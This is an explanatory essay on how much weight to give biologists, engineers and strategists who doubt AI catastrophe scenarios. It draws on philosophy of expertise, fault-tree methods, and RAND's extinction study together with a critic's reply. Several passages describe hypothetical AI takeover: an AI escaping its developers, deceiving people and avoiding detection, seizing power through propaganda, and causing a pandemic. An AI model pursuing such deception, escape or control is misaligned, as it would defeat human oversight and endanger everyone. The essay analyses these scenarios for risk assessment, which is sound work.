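# How much weight to give biologists, manufacturers, logisticians and military experts when they doubt an AI catastrophe scenario

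## What adjacent experts know, and why their doubts about AI scenarios are hard to weigh

Many scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe depend on physical tasks, such as growing a pathogen, building a fleet of robots or winning a war. Virologists, production engineers and army officers know far more about these tasks than AI researchers do, and they often doubt the scenarios. Readers deciding how far those doubts should lower the probability of a catastrophe usually cannot check the biology or the machine learning, so they have to judge the experts.

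A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, such as terrorists using AI to kill people on a vast scale. A *pathway* is one chain of steps within a threat model. For example, the terrorists might get an AI model's help with a virus, make it, and release it before health authorities notice. An *adjacent expert* is an expert in a physical field that a pathway involves, but not in AI, such as a virologist who has never trained a model. A forecaster is an *insider* if they work in the field the forecast is about, and an *outsider* if they don't. The same virologist is an insider on whether a virus will grow in a dish and an outsider on what AI models will be able to do in 2030. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as telling from the look of a cell culture that it is about to fail.

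### The disagreement in 2026

The disagreement is easiest to see in biology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* says its reporters privately asked almost every AI leader they dealt with which risk from AI worried them most, and almost all named a killer pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. It does not name these leaders, and it says the scenario is not likely. But company heads have voiced the same worry in public. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among the signatories of an open letter on AI-derived biological weapons.

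Quite a few scientists think present safeguards are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in the magazine's Japanese edition. One common reason for calm is that a beginner with a chatbot would still lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes with training. Some biologists think this reassurance is misplaced, including Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who write in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* for a group of scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio with about sixty years of laboratory experience between them. Another doubt comes from military strategy. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, attackers rarely use biological weapons partly because they are bad weapons, since nobody can time or aim a virus and a vaccination programme to protect one's own side is hard to hide.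 Strategists have studied this logic well, but people who discuss AI and bioweapons recognise it less.

Axios supports the AI leaders' worry with a survey, but readers need to know who answered it to interpret its numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 people in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which panellists see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. The study defined an expert as someone with "substantial knowledge, professional experience, or research contributions" concerning harms from AI. Panellists needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, a governance organisation or a policy think tank, or three substantive contributions to research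 on AI governance and risk. A virologist with thirty years of laboratory experience but no work on AI would therefore not have qualified.

Panellists rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, and 84 claimed expertise in the category that includes biological weapons. The published breakdown of the panel covers region, employer, gender and area of AI risk but not scientific training, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 84 had ever worked with a virus.

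The panel's average for that category was a 21% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies add no new precautions, and 12% if they take cost-effective ones. The category includes cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and chemical and nuclear weapons, so neither figure is the probability of an engineered pandemic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", but a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would also meet the paper's definition. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panellists are specialists in AI risk without a record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. The survey is decent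 evidence of what people who study AI risk believe, but close to no evidence of what biologists believe.

### Choosing between experts without being one

Philosophers know the reader's difficulty as the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a layperson who hears two putative experts contradict each other and has no opinions of her own in their field that she trusts. He listed five kinds of evidence she could use:

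- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", meaning people who judge experts, including those who award degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thought that track records may be the best of these, but they are the hardest to get for a catastrophe that has never happened. He points out that some statements are *esoteric* at first, meaning only a specialist can tell whether they are true, and later become *exoteric*, meaning anyone can check them. Hardly anybody today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown expertise that a novice can verify. Novices can check a forecast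 of catastrophe this way only if the catastrophe happens, and by then the check is of little use. If it doesn't happen, we learn little about which forecaster was better. Suppose one expert gave a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic by 2030 and another gave 1%. If there is no such pandemic, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so it favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. We can still judge experts by their accuracy on smaller and nearer questions, which researchers have measured.

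Credentials also count for somewhat less here. A doctorate in virology shows that its holder has mastered the field's methods and established facts. It is good evidence that she knows how hard a procedure is for a graduate student today, but much weaker evidence that she knows how hard it will be for a novice using the AI models of 2030.

Agreement among experts looks like the obvious tie-breaker, and Goldman's most technical argument shows how it can mislead. He measures the worth of an opinion by its *likelihood ratio*: how probable the opinion is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Let H be the claim that some laboratory step is beyond an amateur, and let X and Y stand for two virologists' each believing H. The two opinions together have the ratio

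$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

In an invented example, the first virologist would believe H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Her opinion then has a ratio of 2, and a reader who began at 50% should move to 67%. If an equally reliable colleague independently reached the same view, the combined ratio would be 4 and the reader should move to 80%. But if the colleague is just as likely to agree with her when she is wrong as when she is right, his opinion has a ratio of 1, and the reader should stay at 67% however many such colleagues agree. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may presume independence until there is evidence against it. Goldman replied that people in one field very commonly take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same few authorities. His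 point applies both to virologists who learned from the same teachers that the work is difficult and to AI researchers who read the same essays about bioweapons.

Evidence about experts' interests is easier to use here, because readers can collect it before any catastrophe happens. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs: 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The public-health writer Katelyn Jetelina applies the same test to AI companies in *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), which Portside reposted from her newsletter. She asks whether talk of doom is a way to advertise AI's power before a share sale, and says she does not know but guesses that the truth is somewhere in the middle. Health experts have interests too. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) quotes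 Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID response, on how small a change separates a gene therapy from a harmful virus. Jha has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats. A biologist whose laboratory would have to follow new safety rules has a reason to play down the risk. Because people on every side have such motives, the test mostly gives a reader reason to discount everyone's claims a little.

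Another response to expert disagreement is to judge the arguments directly, regardless of who makes them. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligent AI, recommends this because it takes disagreement among AI scientists as a sign of an immature field. That may be right about AI, but it gives no reason to set aside experts in older fields such as virology, and a layperson who tries to settle a virological dispute on its merits will probably do it badly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* criticizes Goldman's approach but agrees with him that judging the arguments directly is extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them such a large advantage.

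Goldman proposes an indirect method instead. A novice who cannot check the premises can still notice when one side keeps answering the other's objections but gets no answers to its own, and can take this as an inconclusive sign that this side knows more. He warns that quick and polished delivery is a poor guide, since debaters can train for it. With that caution, the method works as well for future events as for past ones. If strategists point out that a virus is a bad weapon, an untrained reader can see whether the people who forecast an attack have a reply.

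### Trespassing in both directions

Goldman's novice knows which field the question belongs to, but the question of whether AI will help someone cause a pandemic belongs to several, and most people who answer it are experts in only one. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. Ballantyne's best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. For Ballantyne, expertise in a field means having enough of its evidence and enough skill at interpreting it. He calls a question *hybridized* when a reliable answer takes evidence or skills from two or more fields, and he holds that someone who knows she lacks the evidence or skills from one of them has reason to be less confident.

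AI-assisted bioterrorism spans several fields, and both AI specialists and biologists make claims about it that go beyond their expertise. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* uses AI models' test results to argue that public access to virologist-level models raises biological risk by orders of magnitude. The article treats risk as depending on how many people have the skills, whether they intend to build a weapon, and how much harm it could do. Test scores are evidence only about the number of people with the skills, and only if AI advice leads to success in the lab. They provide no evidence about intent, which is the strategists' subject. A biologist who replies that no chatbot will ever teach an amateur this work is also going beyond their expertise, because that claim is a forecast about AI.

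Ballantyne examines three excuses that a trespasser might offer. Both camps could use any of them. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, as when a biologist dismisses all AI forecasting as hype. The second is that one's own evidence already settles the matter, which is rarely true when other experts still dispute the question. The third, and most tempting, is that one's skills carry over, so that a person who reasons well about software will reason well about viruses. But in one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when researchers recast it as a problem about warfare. People who lack knowledge in a field also tend to lack the means to notice, so a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether he is trespassing.

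Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never says who gets to decide which questions belong to which field, and that he neglects the good that outsiders can do. The objection has some force. If everyone kept to their own field, nobody would estimate the risk, because hardly anyone has mastered virology, machine learning and military strategy. Ballantyne himself suspects that most important questions require some trespassing, and he wants people to do it with colleagues from the other field. He also lets experts stay within their own field by speaking conditionally. A virologist can say, "If AI gives only written advice, most beginners will still fail at this step." Her expertise covers what beginners could do with written advice, so a reader can give that claim far more weight than her view on whether AI will stay limited to such advice.

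### Doing the work and talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have worked for years on how much of another field a person needs to know before her opinion on it counts. Their paper *The Third Wave of Science Studies* distinguishes *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a field's work, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk competently with those who do it. Collins himself is an example of the second. According to a review in American Scientist, he studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves until he could discuss their subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he can neither run their experiments nor work through their mathematics.

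Some weaker kinds of knowledge rank below these two levels. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the pair's later book, lists "beer-mat knowledge" (such as knowing how a bishop moves, which doesn't make someone a chess player), popular understanding, and *primary source knowledge*, which comes from reading a field's own papers. Someone with primary source knowledge can sound well informed without knowing which papers the field takes seriously.

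An AI researcher who has read a lot of virology has primary source knowledge, and so does a virologist who has read a lot about AI. Neither has interactional expertise, which comes from long conversation with practitioners. A reader can ask of any doubter or alarmist whether they have done the work, spent years among people who do it, or only read about it. Contributory expertise, which comes from doing the work, matters most where tacit knowledge does, at the lab bench or on the factory floor. A person who can talk to all the specialists may be more useful than any one of them for putting the parts of a pathway together. Some institutions try to bring specialists together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable at which specialists in AI, biology and technology policy discussed the risk. A virologist at such a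 meeting can tell an AI researcher which step he has wrong, though a few hours of talk will not give either of them interactional expertise.

### Two ways to go wrong

A reader can give adjacent experts too much weight, usually by treating their authority on one step as authority on the whole pathway. For example, a virologist may correctly say that amateurs fail at a procedure today, and the reader may then dismiss the threat altogether. If the pathway turns out to be feasible, governments and companies will have delayed safeguards that take years to build, and people will die as a result.

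People who know AI well easily make the opposite error of giving the experts too little weight, because they take every practical objection for a failure of imagination. Money and attention then go to a small danger or the wrong one, and laboratories doing useful research face restrictions that protect nobody. Readers who dismiss the experts also lose their knowledge of which steps toward a catastrophe are hardest, which is what defenders most need to learn. And baseless warnings make people slower to believe the next one.

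Wrongly dismissing a real pathway is probably a worse mistake than taking a false one seriously. That justifies more precaution, but it doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, so it shouldn't raise the probability estimate. A 1% chance of a million deaths is ten thousand deaths in expectation, and a government can spend heavily to prevent them without claiming the chance is 10%.

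## Dividing a scenario into claims and matching each claim to the right expert

A virologist who calls an AI bioweapon scenario far-fetched could be doubting any part of it. She may think that AI models give poor laboratory advice, that beginners couldn't follow good advice, that the virus would die out after a few infections, or that health authorities would contain it. Her training is much more relevant to some of these doubts than to others, so a reader needs to know which ones she has.

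One of Ballantyne's hybridized questions is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. Answering it requires evidence from palaeontology, geology, climatology, oceanography and other fields. The question is easier to handle in parts, because a palaeontologist can say when particular species died out and a geologist can say when an asteroid struck, without either having to judge the other's evidence. Readers can divide an AI scenario into claims in the same way.

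### Writing the chain

Nuclear engineers were dividing disaster scenarios into smaller events in the 1970s. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which used two kinds of diagram to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure. An *event tree* starts from one event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A *fault tree* starts from the disaster and works back through its causes, joining them with AND if all of them are needed and with OR if any one is enough.

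How much an expert's doubt should count depends on whether the claims are joined by AND or OR. If a pathway needs both a working virus and a way to spread it, refuting either claim refutes the pathway. If attackers could either grow the virus or steal it, an expert who shows that they can't grow it has ruled out only one option. It therefore helps to write each claim as a result the attackers need, such as "the group obtains a working virus", and to list the ways of getting that result underneath.

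Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt these methods to AI. For each scenario they estimate how many groups would attempt the attack, how often each would try in a year, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack would do. They make these estimates first for attackers who use little or no AI, then estimate how AI would change them. This order helps when consulting adjacent experts, because a virologist can say how often attackers without AI would fail at a step even if she knows nothing about AI models. Murray and colleagues have tested the method mostly on cyberattacks, so there is less evidence that it works for pathways with difficult physical steps.

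How finely should a reader divide the chain? Murray and colleagues cite a very coarse division by Wisakanto and colleagues:

$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misused} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm occurs} \mid \text{misused})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". AI researchers can judge the first factor, and people who study terrorists can say something about the second. But for a bioweapon, the third factor combines virology, manufacturing and public health, so no single expert can judge it. It is reasonable to stop dividing once each claim falls within a single kind of expertise.

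AI companies don't always divide their scenarios this finely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Meta says it maps the causal pathways to catastrophic outcomes, and suggests that Meta identify the individual steps of each pathway more precisely. An outside virologist can correct a step only if the company has written it down.

### Six kinds of claim

Once the chain is on paper, the reader can mark each claim as one of six kinds:

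- **AI ability:** what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by some date. The people who build and test models have the best evidence.
- **AI goals:** what a system would try to do, including whether it would refuse to help a terrorist. This is the subject of alignment research, which is a young field.
- **Physical possibility:** whether nature allows the thing at all. Virologists, physicists and climate scientists can judge this, depending on the threat.
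- **Production and supply:** whether anyone can make enough of it and get it where it needs to go. Laboratory scientists, production engineers and logisticians know most about this.
- **Human response:** what people do, from attackers choosing a weapon to officials closing a border. Strategists, intelligence analysts and public-health officials have relevant experience.
- **Scale of harm:** how many people die and whether societies recover. Epidemiologists and disaster researchers can help up to a point, but nobody has data on the end of humanity. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of its possible causes, warns of deep uncertainty and methodological problems.

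An expert's doubt deserves full weight only on claims in her own field. Suppose a reader gives a 40% chance to the claim that a group could grow a certain virus from written advice, and a virologist with long experience of such work gives it 10%. The reader should move most of the way to her figure. Her forecasts about AI deserve much less weight. But if a pathway to catastrophe depends on the group growing the virus, lowering that step's probability from 40% to 10% cuts the probability of the whole pathway to a quarter of what it was, provided the probabilities of the other steps stay the same.

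Some claims need two kinds of expert. The claim that a model gives good laboratory advice is about AI ability, but a biologist has to judge the advice. Murray and colleagues say that few people are expert in both AI and the field where the harm would occur. They have tried using language models to make some of the estimates, after checking the models against human experts.

Another way round the shortage is to put numbers on the conditional statements that Ballantyne allows. A *conditional forecast* is a probability that assumes something else is true. Murray and colleagues cite an example in which Righetti and Halstead ask how much likelier an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza. Experts on epidemics and terrorism can answer that, and other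 researchers can test the assumption separately.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to work out whether an AI could kill every human being. Vermeer, a physical scientist, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, and that they began as sceptics.

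They started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong, which had to kill everyone and not just collapse civilisation. They examined three technologies that an AI might exploit: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

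The team judged that some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the world's nine nuclear powers. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thinks that a few thousand survivors could revive the species. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill about 99.99995%. Vermeer writes that engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they infected, but that an AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. The report is more guarded. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes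 the team as saying it could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

The sceptics found the third technology the hardest to dismiss. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The mass of gas needed is less than the mass of plastic produced each year. According to The Sociable, the report calls this scenario a "potential falsification of our hypothesis" but says AI's role in it is unclear.

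Vermeer and his colleagues also listed four things that an AI would need in order to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running with no humans to maintain it

They concluded that an AI without all four would fail.

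### What the study could settle

The team's training best suited it to judge physical sufficiency, meaning whether a weapon could kill everyone if someone used it to the full. It concluded that nuclear weapons could not, pathogens possibly could, and the gases could. A reader who had heard only that RAND doubts AI could cause extinction would probably have expected the answer to be no for all three. Even the answer for nuclear weapons depends partly on production and supply, because it applies to the warheads that exist today, and an AI with factories might build more.

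The team set aside the claim about AI goals. Vermeer says they asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. That was a sensible way to limit the work, but it means the result doesn't give a probability of extinction. Physical scientists can argue that an AI would need to run without human maintainers, one of the four requirements on the team's list, but whether it will be able to do so depends on robotics and on how power grids are run. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps by accident. This is a forecast about AI, and it deserves much less weight than the calculations about warheads.

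Claims about AI and robots also go out of date faster than claims about fallout. The Sociable quotes the report as saying that, after enough deaths, the infrastructure on which AI "currently depends" would almost certainly shut down. RAND warns in a separate paper on robotics that millions of robots may need only a software update to embody "AI-enabled adversaries". If such robots could also maintain power stations, there would be much less reason to expect a shutdown.

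Vermeer also argues in his article that AI development shouldn't be halted, because people want its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. Readers may agree with him, but his physical findings don't make him an authority on that trade-off.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, replied the following month. It objected that a far more intelligent AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three technologies RAND had picked. It mainly argued that RAND had the order of events wrong, because people who seize power seldom kill the whole population and instead show enough force to make it give in. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million, and was followed by the country's surrender.

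On this view, an AI could first take control with the help of propaganda or of people it paid with stolen money. Nobody could then remove it, so it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It would not need one weapon that could kill everyone.

This is a good answer to RAND's physical findings, which assume that survivors can scatter, hide and rebuild. People under an AI's permanent control might not be able to do that. Two of the four requirements also become easier to meet, because an AI in control already commands the physical systems and has time to build machines to replace its human maintainers. It would still need a reason to kill people, but not necessarily hatred. If it wanted land and energy for other purposes, extinction could be a side effect, a possibility that RAND's first requirement excludes.

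But the reply depends entirely on an earlier claim, that an AI can take control in the first place, and offers little evidence for it. Rotterdam is a weak precedent because a German army was already fighting inside the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and Britain did not surrender under a much deadlier bombing campaign that began later that year. Military experts could add a good deal about what makes a country surrender. People might also notice an AI's attempt in time to stop it, and some researchers already work on how to respond. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, advise governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start.

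The Observatory has shown that RAND's study can't rule out extinction, but it hasn't shown that extinction is likely. The remaining dispute is mostly about what AI could do and how humans would respond, and a better fallout calculation wouldn't settle either question. RAND researchers have considered the situation the Observatory describes in another exercise, in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

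### Routes that nobody wrote down

The Observatory's objection to the three technologies points to a general weakness in this procedure. A chain covers only the routes its author thought of. Reactor engineers can accept this because valves don't adapt to safety measures, but an intelligent attacker who finds one route blocked will look for another. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that classical risk assessment assumes people can identify in advance the ways a system might fail. They say this doesn't hold for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. RAND's team recognised part of the problem. According to The Sociable, the report says a capable adversary might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill everybody.

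People are also bad at noticing what a diagram leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, a study first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some versions lacked whole branches. People who saw these versions should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems", but they largely failed to. Experienced garage mechanics did better, but even they raised their estimate for that branch by only about half as much as they should have. People also judged a cause more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one, which is a reason to be careful about dividing a chain too finely.

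An AI researcher who writes a scenario without ever having worked in a laboratory may leave out steps at which the attackers would fail, which makes the pathway look too easy, while a virologist who reviews it may make it look too hard by considering only the methods her own laboratory uses. Before asking her for probabilities, a reader could ask her to add the missing steps and then suggest other ways to get the same result. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a more systematic method, which works forwards from an AI system's characteristics and backwards from the possible harms. Neither method will find every route, so the probability of one pathway is only a lower bound on the probability of the catastrophe. An expert who refutes that pathway lowers the total only by the amount it contributed.

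### Extinction and smaller catastrophes

The procedure can also fail if someone asks the expert about the wrong outcome. People in AI often give their "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that some mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that discussions of catastrophic and existential risk sometimes lead to different recommendations. If a biologist says that no virus could kill everyone, a government deciding whether to pay for vaccine factories has learned very little, because a disease that killed one in 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would still kill a million.

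RAND's nuclear finding is easy to misuse in this way. RAND considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons: governments might build it into their decisions, it might deceive the people who can order a launch, or it might gain control without authorisation. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that RAND treats the last two as serious risks, and that its report is reassuring only because RAND expects some people to survive the war. That expectation is of little use to officials deciding how far to let AI into nuclear command, who need to know how likely a war is.

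According to another RAND report (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 because of both events that could seriously set back civilisation and events that could end the species. Readers can avoid confusing the two by asking experts about several levels of harm at once. Saeri and colleagues asked their panellists to spread their probabilities across different severities for each risk, and a virologist could do the same for a single step of a scenario.

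The table lists the claims in one version of RAND's pathogen scenario, in which an AI that has escaped its developers' control causes a pandemic. Extinction would require all of the claims to be true, but a million deaths would require only the first six.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Who can judge it | Do a million deaths require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI can plan a long operation and hide it | AI ability | Researchers who test models on long tasks and for deception | Yes |
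| The AI tries to cause mass death | AI goals | Alignment researchers | Yes |
| A pathogen can spread worldwide and kill millions | Physical possibility | Virologists and epidemiologists, who can point to past pandemics | Yes |
| People or robots make and release it for the AI | Production and supply | Laboratory scientists, production engineers and roboticists | Yes |
| Nobody involved realises and raises the alarm in time | Human response | Intelligence analysts and criminologists | Yes |
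| Health authorities fail to contain the outbreak | Human response | Public-health officials and emergency planners | Yes |
| The pathogen kills almost everyone it infects | Physical possibility | Virologists and evolutionary biologists | No |
| The AI keeps its power and computers running without people | Production and supply | Grid engineers, data-centre operators and roboticists | No |
| Too few people survive in isolated places to revive the species | Scale of harm | Epidemiologists, demographers and anthropologists | No |

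## Finding out whether "it can't be done" means a law of nature or present practice

An expert who says something can't be done may mean that it would break a law of nature, as a perpetual-motion machine would, or that nobody has worked out how to do it. The first meaning settles the matter, but the second is a much weaker objection because many AI scenarios assume a system that is better than people at working things out. Experts don't always make clear which they mean, so the reader has to ask.

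### Four kinds of objection

An expert's objection is strongest when the step would break a physical limit. A factory can't use more energy than it receives, and a machine can't copy itself from elements that aren't there. Greater intelligence doesn't remove such limits. The objection can still fail if the expert has miscalculated, or if the limit applies only to a design that the scenario doesn't require.

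An expert who says "it can't be done" often means only that nobody knows a method. This objection is much weaker when applied to a far more capable AI, because the scenario assumes that the AI is good at finding methods. How much weight the objection still deserves depends on how hard people have looked. A failure by three people over a year is weak evidence, but if hundreds of chemists have tried for decades, a method is probably hard to find, and finding it may take experiments that even a brilliant planner has to wait for.

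Some steps are possible but too slow, too expensive or too dependent on skill. An AI might earn or steal the money. It might also talk an unskilled person through the work, though whether it could is the main dispute in biology. But it can't easily speed up cells that divide once a day. Manufacturers raise a similar objection when they doubt how fast robot factories could build more robot factories.

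The expert may also think that someone would stop the attack. That depends less on the attacker's ability than on its lead over the defenders. An AI that hid its plans better than any criminal might defeat today's police, but the police of 2030 will have AI too. Someone who has spent years catching human attackers knows a lot about the mistakes people make, but much less about whether an AI would make them.

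Asking the expert "If the AI could do X, would your objection still stand?" separates these objections fairly well. X should be a specific ability, such as correctly predicting how any two molecules will react, and not the disputed outcome itself, because assuming that outcome would force the expert to say no. An expert who says yes, and keeps saying yes as the reader makes X more impressive, is probably describing a physical limit. If she says no, her doubt rests partly on a forecast that AI won't be able to do X, and AI researchers are better placed to judge that.

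Her reply also lets the reader estimate the step's probability. Suppose an engineer gives a step a 1% chance with today's methods and a 30% chance if AI could do X, and AI researchers give a 20% chance that AI will be able to do X. The step's probability is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1%, or about 7%. An engineer who answered only "1%" would be assuming, perhaps without noticing, that AI won't be able to do X.

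### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to consider whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the air. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy they released might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained in a Los Alamos report why they didn't expect this. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their central finding, that radiation would always carry away more energy than the reactions produced.

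Their argument compares two rates. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, the products fly off and warm the surrounding nuclei, which pass energy on to electrons. Electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. The authors therefore calculated a safety factor:

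$$S = \frac{\text{energy lost to radiation per second}}{\text{energy released by fusion per second}}$$

If S is greater than 1, the fire goes out.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists deliberately overstated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit of particle energy). Even so, S stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it shrank as the air grew hotter and fell below 3 near a temperature equivalent to 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

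No bomb then being considered could have come close to that point. The paper estimated that a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius, which would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium. In a ball that large, the radiation would also take extra energy from hot electrons on its way out and cool the air further. The paper concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

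This is about as good as an objection can be. It names the process that would stop the fire, uses assumptions unfavourable to its own conclusion and states how much margin was left. It also passes the test question. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require sea water with about twenty times its actual content of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons. An AI that designed far better bombs than people do would still face the same shortage of deuterium.

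### The Castle Bravo test

Eight years later, Los Alamos physicists made another bad miscalculation, this time of a hydrogen bomb's yield. The United States tested the bomb, under the name Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The physicists expected 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

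Lithium-7, the more common form of lithium, played only a small part in Castle Bravo's yield, according to modern Los Alamos simulations reported in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024). Colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own programs. The usual explanation for the size of the explosion, repeated in Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, is that the designers didn't realise how much the lithium in the fuel would add. The common version of that explanation is false because it attributes the extra yield to an overlooked reaction in which fast neutrons turn lithium-7 into fuel for more fusion.

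The story was easy to believe because physicists' estimates of that reaction rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. It appears in popular histories and even in Los Alamos's internal documents, which shows that insiders can be wrong for decades about why one of their own forecasts failed. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculation, perhaps in how it modelled materials under extreme conditions, and they think the real cause may never be known.

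The Bravo yield was between 2.1 and 2.5 times the prediction. An error that large in the 1946 calculation would have eliminated most or all of the atmospheric safety factor at its lowest point. The 1946 result still deserves more trust than the Bravo prediction, because the Bravo designers made a best estimate, which could miss in either direction, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a worst case. An expert who offers a number should therefore be able to say whether it is a best estimate or a worst case, and how large an error would change her conclusion.

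### Drexler and Smalley on molecular machines

Chemists have argued over a much less clear-cut claim of impossibility. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler imagined *molecular assemblers*, machines that would build things by moving reactive molecules into precise positions. He later described desktop factories full of these machines, which could make large objects, including more factories. Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a form of carbon, thought assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented their exchange of letters in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News.

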